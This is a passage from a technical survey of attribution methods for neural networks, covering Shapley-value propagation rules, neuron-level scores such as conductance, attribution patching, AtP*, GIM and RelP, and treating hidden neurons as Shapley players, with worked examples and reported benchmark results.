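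In h2, each group has one member, so the rule gives the exact scores. In h1, both inputs lower the sum, so they form a single group, which gets the whole change and divides it in the ratio 1 to 2. This is the Rescale rule again. Each pair in the table gives the score of x1 and then that of x2:

| | Exact Shapley | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |
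| Through h2 | (−1/2, 3/2) | (−1, 2) | (−1/2, 3/2) |
| Total | (0, 2) | (−2/3, 8/3) | (−1/6, 13/6) |

RevealCancel cuts the error in each score from 2/3 to 1/6. It also fixes the Rescale rule's error on the minimum of two inputs, which is to give all the credit to the smaller one. A network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). On the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, RevealCancel assigns 1/2 to the positive group inside the ReLU and −1/2 to the negative group. Because the ReLU is subtracted, x1 gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and x2 gets 1/2, which are their Shapley values.

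### Both rules as coarse partitions

*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) describes the Rescale and RevealCancel rules as versions of one approximation. The approximation splits a neuron's inputs into K groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides that value among the group's members in proportion to their contributions. Rescale uses one group, and RevealCancel uses two, split at a contribution of zero. Other numbers of groups and other dividing lines are possible.

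A different line can easily make some scores less accurate. In the example, a line at −1.5 would separate the two inputs of h1, which contribute −1 and −2, and make the scores through h1 exact. But it would group the two inputs of h2, which contribute −1 and 2, and bring back the Rescale error there. Three groups, with lines at −1.5 and 0, would make the scores through both neurons exact.

Computation grows quickly with finer partitions, because K groups have 2^K coalitions. The Rescale rule needs 2 payoffs per neuron, RevealCancel needs 4, and ten groups would need 1,024. A neuron in a large network can have thousands of inputs, so giving each input its own group is infeasible. Even if it were feasible, only the scores within each neuron would be exact. That would be enough in the example, because the output adds up the hidden neurons, but with another nonlinear layer on top, the chained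 scores would again be approximate.

### Chains of different models

The components in the chain can be separate models as well as layers of one network. Chen and colleagues' method, Generalized DeepSHAP (G-DeepSHAP), handles a series of models in which the output of one is an input of the next. It uses the Rescale rule for neural networks, exact formulas for linear models, and TreeSHAP, an existing exact algorithm, for ensembles of decision trees.

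Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score that another company computes. Compared with a baseline applicant, the credit score is 0.2 higher, and this contributes 0.3 to the bank's output. The credit company explains its 0.2 as 0.15 from a clean payment record and 0.05 from the age of the accounts. Multiplying both by 0.3/0.2 gives 0.225 and 0.075, which add up to the 0.3 that the bank assigned to the credit score. In general, the rule for an input i is:

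score of i = Σj (score of i for hj) × (score of hj for the output) / (change in hj)

If an intermediate value has not changed, the rule sets the quotient to zero. The total stays the same at every stage, as in DeepLIFT.

The bank and the credit company don't have to show each other their models. The bank sends the company the scores for its intermediate inputs, and the company returns scores for the original inputs. They do have to cooperate and use the same baselines. Kernel SHAP, by contrast, has to run the whole chain of models thousands of times.

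### Many baselines instead of one average

Marginal Shapley values average the scores from many single baselines, but Deep SHAP averages the inputs first and uses the result as its only baseline. The two procedures agree for a linear model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, proves that the generalised chain is also exact when every model in it is linear. For other models, averaging the inputs first can change what the scores measure.

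With just two background examples for the example network, (0, 0) and (0, 2), the outputs are 0 and 3, which average 3/2. The scores for the input (1, 2) should therefore add up to 2 − 3/2 = 1/2. Using the average of the two examples, (0, 1), as a single baseline gives Shapley scores of (−1, 1), which add up to 0 because the output there is also 2. Scoring against each example separately and then averaging gives (−1/2, 1), which adds up to 1/2. G-DeepSHAP therefore runs the chain once per baseline and averages the results.

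Chen and colleagues show the effect with a small image classifier on photographs of dark objects, including a black horse. With a single black image as the baseline, dark pixels got almost no credit. With 1,000 training images as baselines, the same pixels got a large share. The same bias appeared with integrated gradients and a sampling method, so it comes from the baseline, not from the chain.

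Baselines can also be chosen to fit the question. Chen and colleagues explained a 74-year-old man's prediction from a model that uses American health-survey data to predict death within 15 years. When they compared him with everyone in the survey, his age and gender dominated the scores. When they compared him with other older men, gender no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more. They recommend grouping people by features that patients cannot change, such as age and gender, and taking baselines from the nearest group.

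In an ablation test on 1,137 older men, the matched baselines identified important features much better than baselines from the whole population did. The test replaced each removed feature with its average among older men, so it measured what the matched baselines were designed to capture. The result confirms that they work as Chen and colleagues intended, but not that they are better for other questions.

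### Speed, ablation results and limits

Chen and colleagues compared G-DeepSHAP with three methods that need only a model's outputs: Kernel SHAP, LIME, and IME, which samples orders in which features are added. In ablation tests, they removed the features with the largest positive or negative scores and measured how the average output changed.

The first test used a convolutional network that extracted features from handwritten digits, followed by decision trees that recognised zeros. G-DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than Kernel SHAP, LIME and IME. When Chen and colleagues removed the top 10% of pixels, it did better than the first two and about as well as IME. Part of the speed gap comes from the number of samples the other methods used, which the 2021 version reports as 100,000 each. Fewer samples would have made them faster but noisier.

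The second test used data on applicants for home-equity loans. Chen and colleagues trained one model on three features to stand in for a fraud score, another on nine features to stand in for a credit score, and a third, the bank's, on both scores and the remaining features. G-DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than Kernel SHAP and IME and matched the best of them when the top five of 22 features were removed. The pipeline was only a simulation, since all three models learned to predict whether the applicant would repay, whereas a real fraud score would have a different target.

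The chain can also end in the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction was. In a model of mortality, Chen and colleagues switched body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. Among people who had died, the scores for the loss clearly showed that weight was causing errors. The scores for survivors did not show this, because the inflated weights made the model more confident that these people would live, which happened to be right.

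These tests show that G-DeepSHAP ranks features usefully, but not how far its scores are from the exact Shapley values. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased. Adding baselines makes its estimates steadier, but they do not converge to the exact values as a sampling method's estimates do with enough samples. Chen and colleagues also note that G-DeepSHAP, like DeepLIFT, does not guarantee implementation invariance.

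For these reasons they recommend it for debugging models and finding leads for closer study, particularly when the model or its input is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer to run exact methods to completion or to use a model that people can understand directly. Their main example, a loan application, is a high-stakes decision, but they argue that neither alternative is feasible there because the models belong to different companies. This is a fair reason to use the method, but it doesn't make an individual applicant's explanation more accurate.

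### Sending distributions forward

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) avoid the chain rule because it does not hold in general for Shapley values. Their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), starts by writing an input's Shapley value as the average of N numbers, one for each coalition size from 0 to N − 1. Each number is the input's average contribution to a random coalition of that size.

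Sampling estimates each of them by running the network on many coalitions. DASP runs the network on a probability distribution that stands for all the coalitions of one size:

1. Choose an input i and a coalition size k. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum over whichever inputs are present. With many inputs, this random sum approximately follows a bell curve, and a formula gives its mean and variance.
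2. Pass the mean and variance through the remaining layers, using versions of each layer that turn the mean and variance of their inputs into those of their outputs.
3. Do the same with input i added, and subtract the first average output from the second.
4. Repeat for other coalition sizes and average the differences.

The variance matters because of the nonlinearities. If the input to a ReLU has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is about 0.4, but a method that tracked only averages would compute 0.

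DASP makes no error on the example network, returning exactly (0, 2), because the network has only two inputs. When one is being scored, only the other can be in a coalition, so there is just one possible coalition of each size. With more inputs, DASP approximates by treating the values at every layer as normally distributed and the neurons within a layer as independent, although they share the same inputs.

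The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of inputs. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, trying every coalition size would take about 615,000 evaluations. Ancona and colleagues found that a small number of evenly spaced sizes was enough. Ten sizes would take 7,840 evaluations, each needing about twice the usual computation because it carries both a mean and a variance. This is still far more computation than a single backward pass.

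Ancona and colleagues measured two kinds of error against reference Shapley values: the typical size of the error in a score, and the agreement between the two rankings of the inputs. They used three networks:

| Task | Inputs | Cases | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 100 | exact, from 262,144 coalitions per case |
| Patterns in DNA sequences | 200 | 50 | sampling until the scores settled |
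| Handwritten digits | 784 | 50 | sampling until the scores settled |

They plot the errors as curves against the number of network evaluations. In all three tasks, DASP came closer to the reference values than integrated gradients, both DeepLIFT rules and removing one input at a time. Sampling and Kernel SHAP needed significantly more evaluations to reach the same error, though sampling eventually overtakes DASP because it converges to the exact values. For the DNA network, the best backward-pass method combined the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers with RevealCancel in the last layer, as Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended for that task.

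These were small networks with weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, for which the mean and variance have convenient formulas. Extending the method to a transformer would first require similar formulas for products and the softmax.

### Building the scores into the network

The other option is to change the network instead of the method. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) builds models called ShapNets out of Shapley modules. Each module contains a small neural network that reads only a few inputs, usually two to four. The module runs this network on every coalition of its inputs, which takes 4 to 16 runs, and outputs the inputs' Shapley values instead of the network's ordinary output.

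A shallow ShapNet has many modules side by side and adds up their outputs. Because Shapley values are linear, if each module's scores are exact, their sum is exact for the whole model. The example network can take this form, with one module for −h1 that outputs (1/2, 1/2) and another for h2 that outputs (−1/2, 3/2). Adding the two outputs gives the inputs scores of 0 and 2, which sum to the prediction, 2.

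This design limits the model because no module can represent an interaction among more inputs than it reads. A deep ShapNet therefore feeds the scores from one layer of modules into the next, and regroups them so that inputs from different modules can interact. Each original input keeps its own position through all the layers. The prediction is the sum of the final scores, so the summing property holds by construction, and an input equal to its baseline value scores zero in every layer. But the final scores are no longer exact Shapley values, because they come from a composition of functions.

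Wang and colleagues define the error as the sum of the absolute errors in the scores, divided by the number of inputs times the sum of the exact scores. On this measure, the Rescale rule's error in the example network is 1/3 and RevealCancel's is 1/12. Their average results for trained ShapNets were as follows:

| Data and network | Built-in scores | Deep SHAP | Kernel SHAP, 77 samples | Kernel SHAP, default samples |
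|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 16 inputs, shallow | below 0.000001 | 3.88 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 |
| Synthetic, 16 inputs, deep | 0.0050 | 3.71 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 |
| Yeast, 8 inputs, shallow | below 0.000001 | 0.52 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Yeast, 8 inputs, deep | 0.050 | 0.31 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Breast cancer, 30 inputs, shallow | 0.0001 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.0019 |
| Breast cancer, 30 inputs, deep | 0.017 | 0.12 | 0.037 | 0.0041 |

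The shallow networks' built-in scores were exact except for rounding, as the theory predicts. The deep networks' scores were not exact, but their errors were at most a sixth as large as Deep SHAP's. Kernel SHAP, with its default of more than 2,000 samples, was more accurate than the deep networks' scores on all three datasets. It was exact with eight inputs, because there are only 256 coalitions to try. It took about 29 times as long to compute as the built-in scores.

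Deep SHAP performs very poorly in this table, but all the networks in it are ShapNets, whose modules have an unusual structure, and the errors may be quite different in an ordinary network. The error measure can also be inflated because it divides by the total change in the output, which may be close to zero. This is probably why Kernel SHAP with default samples had an average error of 213,000 on untrained deep ShapNets. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

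A ShapNet computes its built-in scores in one forward pass, but that pass takes roughly four times the computation of an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Deep SHAP took a little over twice as long as the built-in scores when run on a deep ShapNet. But Deep SHAP on an ordinary network with the same number of parameters took less than half as long as the ShapNet's built-in scores.

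Because the scores are part of the model, developers can also control them during training. On the breast cancer data, a penalty on large scores raised the share of scores at or near zero from 21% to 84%, while accuracy stayed at 96.0%. Deep ShapNets classified 82.1% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 80.0% for a plain convolutional network of similar size and 99.7% for the best model at the time. Anyone who wants to use this approach to explain an existing network, such as a large language model, must replace the network.

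## Scoring hidden neurons with gradients

Only a network built as a ShapNet can produce its own scores. In an existing network, the backward pass that makes a saliency map also computes a derivative for every hidden neuron on its way to the inputs. These derivatives can be discarded if only the map is needed, but keeping them to score neurons takes no extra computation.

In the example network at (1, 2), f = 1 − h1 + h2, so the derivative of f is −1 with respect to h1 and 1 with respect to h2. Multiplying each derivative by the neuron's activation, as gradient times input does with inputs, gives scores of 0 for h1 and 1 for h2. These scores sum to 1, but the output rose by 2, and the missing 1 is again the part that h1 added by switching off.

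### The output, the baseline and the routes

The scores depend on which output the researcher chooses to explain. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) call this the quantity of interest in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They looked for the most influential filters in a middle layer of VGG16, an image classifier, for a photograph of a sports car. When the output was the probability of "sports car", the top two filters responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When it was the probability of "sports car" minus the probability of "convertible", the top filter responded to the hard roof, which distinguishes the two kinds of car.

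Researchers face a similar choice of which output to explain in language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, explain the negative log-probability of the correct next token. They note that the difference between two logits is linear in the final logits, which might make a method that treats the network as linear look more accurate than it is. The difference also depends on which wrong token the researcher picks.

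The neuron also needs a baseline, because its score is its derivative times the change in its activation from that baseline. If the baseline is zero, the change equals the activation, so a neuron that is inactive on this input, such as h1, scores zero no matter how much its inactivity matters. On the reference input (0, 0), h1 has an activation of 1. With that as the baseline, the change is 0 − 1 = −1, and multiplying by the derivative of −1 gives a score of 1.

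The same thing can happen in a language model. Suppose a neuron fires after singular subjects and lowers the logit of "are". On "The parents" the neuron is inactive, which helps the model predict "are". Its attribution is zero with a baseline of zero, but positive when the baseline is its activation on "The parent". Arora and colleagues use such counterfactual baselines when their prompts come in pairs, and zero otherwise.

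In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) use a zero baseline to look for neurons that support knowledge of national cultures. They multiply each neuron's activation by the derivative of the right answer's probability with respect to that activation, which estimates how far the probability would fall if the activation were zero. They then subtract the neuron's score on prompts that lack the question, to exclude neurons that only handle the answer format. Setting the selected neurons to zero, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% but left performance on general language benchmarks largely unchanged. This test cannot find neurons whose inactivity matters, because setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing.

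Finally, the researcher has to decide which paths from a neuron to the output to include. A transformer neuron adds a vector to the residual stream. The neuron's direct effect is the influence this vector has on the final logits without passing through later attention heads or neurons. Its indirect effect comes through later heads and neurons, whose outputs change in response to the vector. An ordinary gradient includes both, so it estimates the total effect.

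Direct effects are easy to compute for every neuron, but they omit influence that passes through later components. In "The secretaries near the cars", any neuron on the word "secretaries" has zero direct effect on the model's prediction after "cars", because it can only affect the last position through an attention head.

Adding up total effects across layers can count the same effect twice. If one neuron influences the output only through a second neuron in a later layer, both get full credit for that effect. Within a layer, the scores can add up to the change in the output only if all the information passes through that layer. The neurons of a transformer's MLP layer do not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past them.

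### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues define a neuron's influence as its gradient averaged over a set of inputs. They cut the network at one layer, so that F(x) = g(z(x)), where z(x) is the list of activations at the cut and g is the rest of the network. The influence of neuron j is

Influence(zj) = ∫ ∂g/∂zj × P(x) dx

where the derivative is taken at z(x), and P is a probability distribution over inputs that the researcher chooses. If P contains only one input, the formula gives the plain gradient. If it covers all the images of a class, the formula shows which neurons tend to matter for that class. It can also cover the straight line from a baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does, and later papers usually mean this version by "internal influence".

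In the example network, the derivatives with respect to h1 and h2 are −1 and 1 at every point on the line, so the internal influences are also −1 and 1. Raising h1 would lower the output, as the −1 indicates. But h1 fell from 1 to 0, which raised the output by 1, so its contribution is 1, not −1.

Leino and colleagues tested the scores on a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG16. They kept only the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence on one class, set the rest to zero, and called the result an expert. The original network recognised 14% of the chainsaw images, and the chainsaw expert recognised 71%. An expert built from the most active neurons recognised 21%. The influence-based experts also did best on the other four classes tested, and none of the experts produced a false positive.

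They tried many combinations of sizes and kept the one with the highest recognition rate, which favours the experts over the original network. This does not explain the gap between the two kinds of expert, because they chose the activation-based experts the same way. A neuron can be very active on an image and still have little to do with the label.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from the integrated gradients of the inputs and ask how much of each score flows through a given neuron y. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over the neurons in a hidden layer, with one term for each neuron. The conductance of y keeps only the term for y:

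Conductance(y) = Σi (xi − xi′) × ∫ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xi dα, from α = 0 to 1

Adding the conductances of all the neurons in the layer restores the full sum, so they inherit the summing property from integrated gradients.

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), h1 is on for the first third. There, its derivative is −1 with respect to both inputs, and the derivative of f with respect to h1 is −1. The share of x1 is therefore 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, and the share of x2 is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Their sum, the conductance of h1, is 1. For h2, the shares are −1 and 2, so the conductance is again 1. Adding the shares by input instead of by neuron gives −2/3 and 8/3, the integrated gradients from before.

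| Score | h1 | h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal influence | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Computed this way, conductance needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input, at every step. It scaled so badly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that none of these derivatives are necessary. Summed over the inputs, (xi − xi′) × ∂y/∂xi is simply the rate at which y changes along the line, so

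Conductance(y) = ∫ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

In practice, one moves the input along the line in small steps, multiplies the neuron's change at each step by the current gradient, and adds up the products. One backward pass per step covers every neuron in the network. This version is called neuron integrated gradients, and *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to a cross-encoder, a model that takes a search query and a document together and scores how well they match.

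Conductance also handles saturation that occurs after the neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a neuron y = 2x whose value the next layer caps at 1, so the output is min(y, 1). (They print "max", but the saturation they describe requires a minimum.) With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, activation times gradient scores y at 0, while conductance scores it at 1, the full rise in the output.

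Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the methods on Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers studied, by removing the highest-scoring filters one at a time. The correlation between a filter's score and the resulting drop in the class score was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient and so favours activation times gradient. That is reasonable, because conductance divides up a total and is not designed to predict the effect of removing one filter.

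In a second test, removing filters in order of conductance changed the predicted label after 3.7 filters on average. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also used each method to choose filters for small classifiers that distinguished five kinds of image. With five filters, the average accuracy over four such tasks was 69% for conductance, 57% for activation times gradient, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 88%, 84%, 73% and 60%. Conductance's lead over the next-best method was larger with five filters than with 20.

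### Attribution patching

Conductance takes many steps, but many researchers who study language models only want to know what would happen if one neuron had the value it takes on another prompt. They can find out by running the model again with that value, which is called counterfactual ablation or activation patching, but this takes one run per neuron. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, 2.7 billion neurons to test.

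Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. For a neuron n, an original prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x′, the estimate is

(n(x′) − n(x)) × ∂L/∂n

where L is the chosen output and the derivative is taken on x. It takes a forward pass on each prompt to record the activations, and one backward pass on x to get the derivatives.

In the example, the estimate for h1 is (1 − 0) × (−1) = −1, and the estimate for h2 is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. Giving either neuron its old value would lower the output by 1. These estimates have the opposite sign to a contribution because they measure the effect of undoing the neuron's change. They are exact here only because nothing nonlinear comes after the hidden layer.

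Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to choose which neurons to test. They rank the neurons by estimated effect, ablate the top ones to measure their actual effect, and discard any that turn out not to matter. Overestimates are therefore fairly harmless, but a neuron whose effect is badly underestimated may never be tested.

The tests used Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the first asked which country Barcelona is in and the second asked the same about Beijing. The tests measured how many runs of the model each method needed to find the neurons with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed far fewer than methods that ablate random groups or blocks of neurons, and it was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated text. The tests compared only rankings, so they do not show how close the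 estimated effects were to the true ones.

The estimate also depends on where in the MLP the neuron's value is taken. Kramár and colleagues take it after the activation function, which removes one nonlinearity from the estimate but makes no difference to a real ablation. Yamamoto and colleagues score the value before the function, so their estimates include that nonlinearity, which can even give a score the wrong sign, as with the GELU.

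### Saturation and cancellation

Even when a neuron's value is taken after the activation function, later layers can make the estimate inaccurate. Attention is a common cause. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two positions, and the first position's score is 5 higher than the second's. The softmax then gives the first position a weight of 0.993. Changing the difference from 5 to −5 would lower that weight by 0.987. But the gradient at a difference of 5 is only 0.0066, and multiplying it by the change of −10 gives an estimated fall of 0.066, which is about fifteen times too small.

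Kramár and colleagues fix this for the queries and keys of attention heads by recomputing the softmax with the swapped-in value and using the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The fix removed most of the large underestimates among attention components but does not change the scores of MLP neurons.

Neurons are more vulnerable to cancellation. Suppose a neuron directly adds 10 to the output and a later layer responds by subtracting 9, so ablating the neuron changes the output by 1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimated effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

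Their fix, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. The score is the average absolute value of the resulting estimates, scaled up slightly to make up for the pass that blocks the neuron's own layer. In a network of ten layers, the neuron above would get an estimate of 10 when the responding layer is blocked, 0 when its own layer is blocked, and 0.1 in the other eight passes, so its GradDrop score is (10 + 0.8) / 9 = 1.2. This is close to the true effect only by luck, since the same neuron in a network of 36 layers would score about 0.38. In both cases, though, the neuron rises high enough in the ranking to have a better chance of a real test.

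AtP* combines the two repairs. On the Barcelona prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, while the median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. This is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have happened between indirect routes.

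Cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for neurons on a single pair and plain attribution patching on a larger set. To check for neurons that either method has missed, they ablate random groups of the low-ranked ones and calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among them.

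### Attention that repairs itself

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an error that gradient-based scores share with real ablation. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and nearly 0 to three positions, and the first two hold the same information. Lowering the first position's attention score moves its weight to the second, so the head's output hardly changes. Each of the two positions therefore looks unimportant when tested alone, although lowering both scores would change the output completely. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair.

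The gradient shows the same thing. If sj is the weight of position j, and gj is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, the derivative with respect to the score aj is

∂z/∂aj = sj × Σk sk (gj − gk)

The difference gj − gk is zero when the two positions hold the same information, and the weight sk is tiny when the information differs, so the derivative is close to zero. Any earlier neuron that works by raising these scores also gets a tiny gradient.

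Their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), recomputes the softmax during the backward pass at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third weight is about 0.003. At GIM's temperature of 2, it rises to 0.04, and the product s1 × s3 that controls the derivative grows about elevenfold. GIM also freezes normalisation layers and halves gradients at products.

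Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and the dataset. The higher temperature brought the gradient closer to the effect of ablating the two largest scores together, but it seems to be the least important of the three changes. In one test, they rated the importance of each token in yes/no questions for Llama 3.2 1B and measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the top tokens. The full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the higher temperature, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the frozen normalisation.

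The higher temperature also makes the score estimate the effect of changing all the interacting attention scores together, though Edin and colleagues acknowledge that changing one early component may not affect them all. GIM may therefore overstate the importance of a neuron that influences only one of two redundant positions, since that neuron has little effect on the output. Edin and colleagues' results on circuits also concern connections between components, not single neurons.

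### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error of attribution patching instead of changing the backward pass. If a patch changes an activation by δ, the Taylor series term after the gradient term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. For example, if the later layers square an activation and the patch moves it from 1 to 3, the true change in the output is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction is ½ × 2² × 2 = 4, and adding it gives the true change of 8.

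Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first estimate. Here it is 1, so the neglected part is as large as the estimate. When δ is so large that a single correction overshoots, they split δ into K smaller steps, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

Their measurements suggest that the estimation errors usually come from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were practically uncorrelated. Correcting a neuron's estimate using only the curvature of its own activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang conclude that AtP* and GIM are incomplete because they make only local corrections. That criticism fits AtP*'s correction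 for queries and keys, but GradDrop and GIM both alter the backward pass through later layers.

The correction needs a second backward pass for each component, because each has its own δ. The reliability score contains the same quantity, so flagging a component already takes as much computation as a one-step correction. Zhang and Wang's procedure screens attention heads, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a thousand of them. Applying it to all 458,752 neurons at every token position would be far too slow, so for neurons it is practical only on a short list.

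### Integrated gradients on activations

Another way to deal with curvature is to integrate over it. The input stays fixed, and the researcher moves a hidden activation in a straight line from its counterfactual value v′ to its actual value v:

IG(v) = (v − v′) × ∫ ∂m/∂v dα, from α = 0 to 1

where m is the chosen output and the derivative is taken at v′ + α(v − v′). If only this neuron moves, the integral is the total change in m between the two values, by the same calculus that proves the summing property. So the score equals the neuron's counterfactual ablation effect exactly, with no error from curvature, saturation or cancellation.

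This exactness has little practical value. Each neuron needs its own path, so ten steps would take ten forward and ten backward passes to estimate an effect that ablating the neuron measures in one forward pass. Arora and colleagues write the formula for one neuron at a time, but their experiments use ten backward passes, too few to move hundreds of thousands of neurons separately. Scoring many neurons from the same few passes requires moving them together.

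Moving a whole layer together, rather than one neuron at a time, changes what the scores measure. Suppose the output is min(a + b, 1), and both a and b go from 0 to 1, so either neuron is enough to bring the output to 1. If a moves alone while b stays at 1, the output is always 1, so a scores 0, and likewise for b. If they move together, the output rises until both reach 1/2 and then stays flat, so each scores 1/2.

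If both neurons are needed, the output is max(a + b − 1, 0), and each neuron scores 1 when it moves alone and 1/2 when they move together. In both cases, the scores from moving the layer together add up to the effect of swapping the whole layer, while moving one neuron alone gives the effect of removing it. The joint scores should therefore disagree with single-neuron ablations wherever neurons back each other up.

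Conductance also divides a total among the neurons of a layer, but it interpolates the input and computes the neurons' activations from it. In the example, h1 falls from 1 to 0 in the first third of the path, whereas interpolating the hidden layer would lower it steadily along the whole path. Both methods give scores of (1, 1) because f is linear in h1 and h2, but the scores could differ if the layer above were nonlinear. Interpolating the hidden layer may also produce combinations of activations that no real input would.

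### RelP

RelP keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but changes the function it differentiates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the gradient through the replacement model for the original prompt and multiply it by the change in the activation:

(n(x′) − n(x)) × ∂L_replacement/∂n

Like attribution patching, this method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the example, it gives the same estimates as attribution patching because the path from the hidden neurons to the output contains nothing to freeze.

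Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real activation patching on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles, and took the difference between the logits of the two names as the output. For the outputs of the MLP layers and for the residual stream, the correlations with activation patching were as follows:

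| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
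| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP was better in every row. The gains were mostly smaller for the outputs of attention layers, and on GPT-2 Small attribution patching did slightly better, at 0.979 compared with 0.962. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention pattern in these experiments, so the improvement came from the other rules.

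RelP did worst on Qwen2 7B, the largest model, where an estimate that saves compute would be most useful. Attribution patching's correlation of 0.006 on GPT-2 Large may be less informative about typical components than it seems, because a few large errors can sharply lower a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was especially poor in the first MLP layer, which acts almost as a second embedding of the token, so a linear approximation is inaccurate there.

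Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all coordinates of each output before comparing the methods. The correlations therefore describe whole layers at each token position, and errors on individual coordinates could cancel in the sum.

A second experiment scored smaller units, neurons and sparse autoencoder features, to find the parts of Pythia 70M that make a verb agree with its subject. Sparse autoencoder features are learned directions used in place of neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues selected the highest-scoring units on 300 examples, replaced everything else with its average, and measured how much of the behaviour survived on 100 new examples. With a tenth of the backward passes, RelP did about as well as ten-step integrated gradients on the full set of features and somewhat better on neurons. Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method independently, applied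 it to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, where it produced smaller circuits than integrated gradients did.

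## Hidden neurons as players in a Shapley game

Attribution patching and RelP estimate the effect of changing one neuron at a time, so they can miss neurons that compensate for each other. The Shapley value accounts for this redundancy, and its definition allows the players to be hidden units, such as the neurons of one layer or all the filters in an image network, as well as inputs.

A coalition is the set of units that the researcher leaves intact while ablating the rest. The payoff can be any number computed by running the network, such as its accuracy on a set of images or one logit on one prompt. In *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) use the change in the loss when they add slight noise to the input, to find the neurons behind fragile predictions. Whatever the payoff, the players' Shapley values add up to its value for the intact network minus its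 value with every player ablated.

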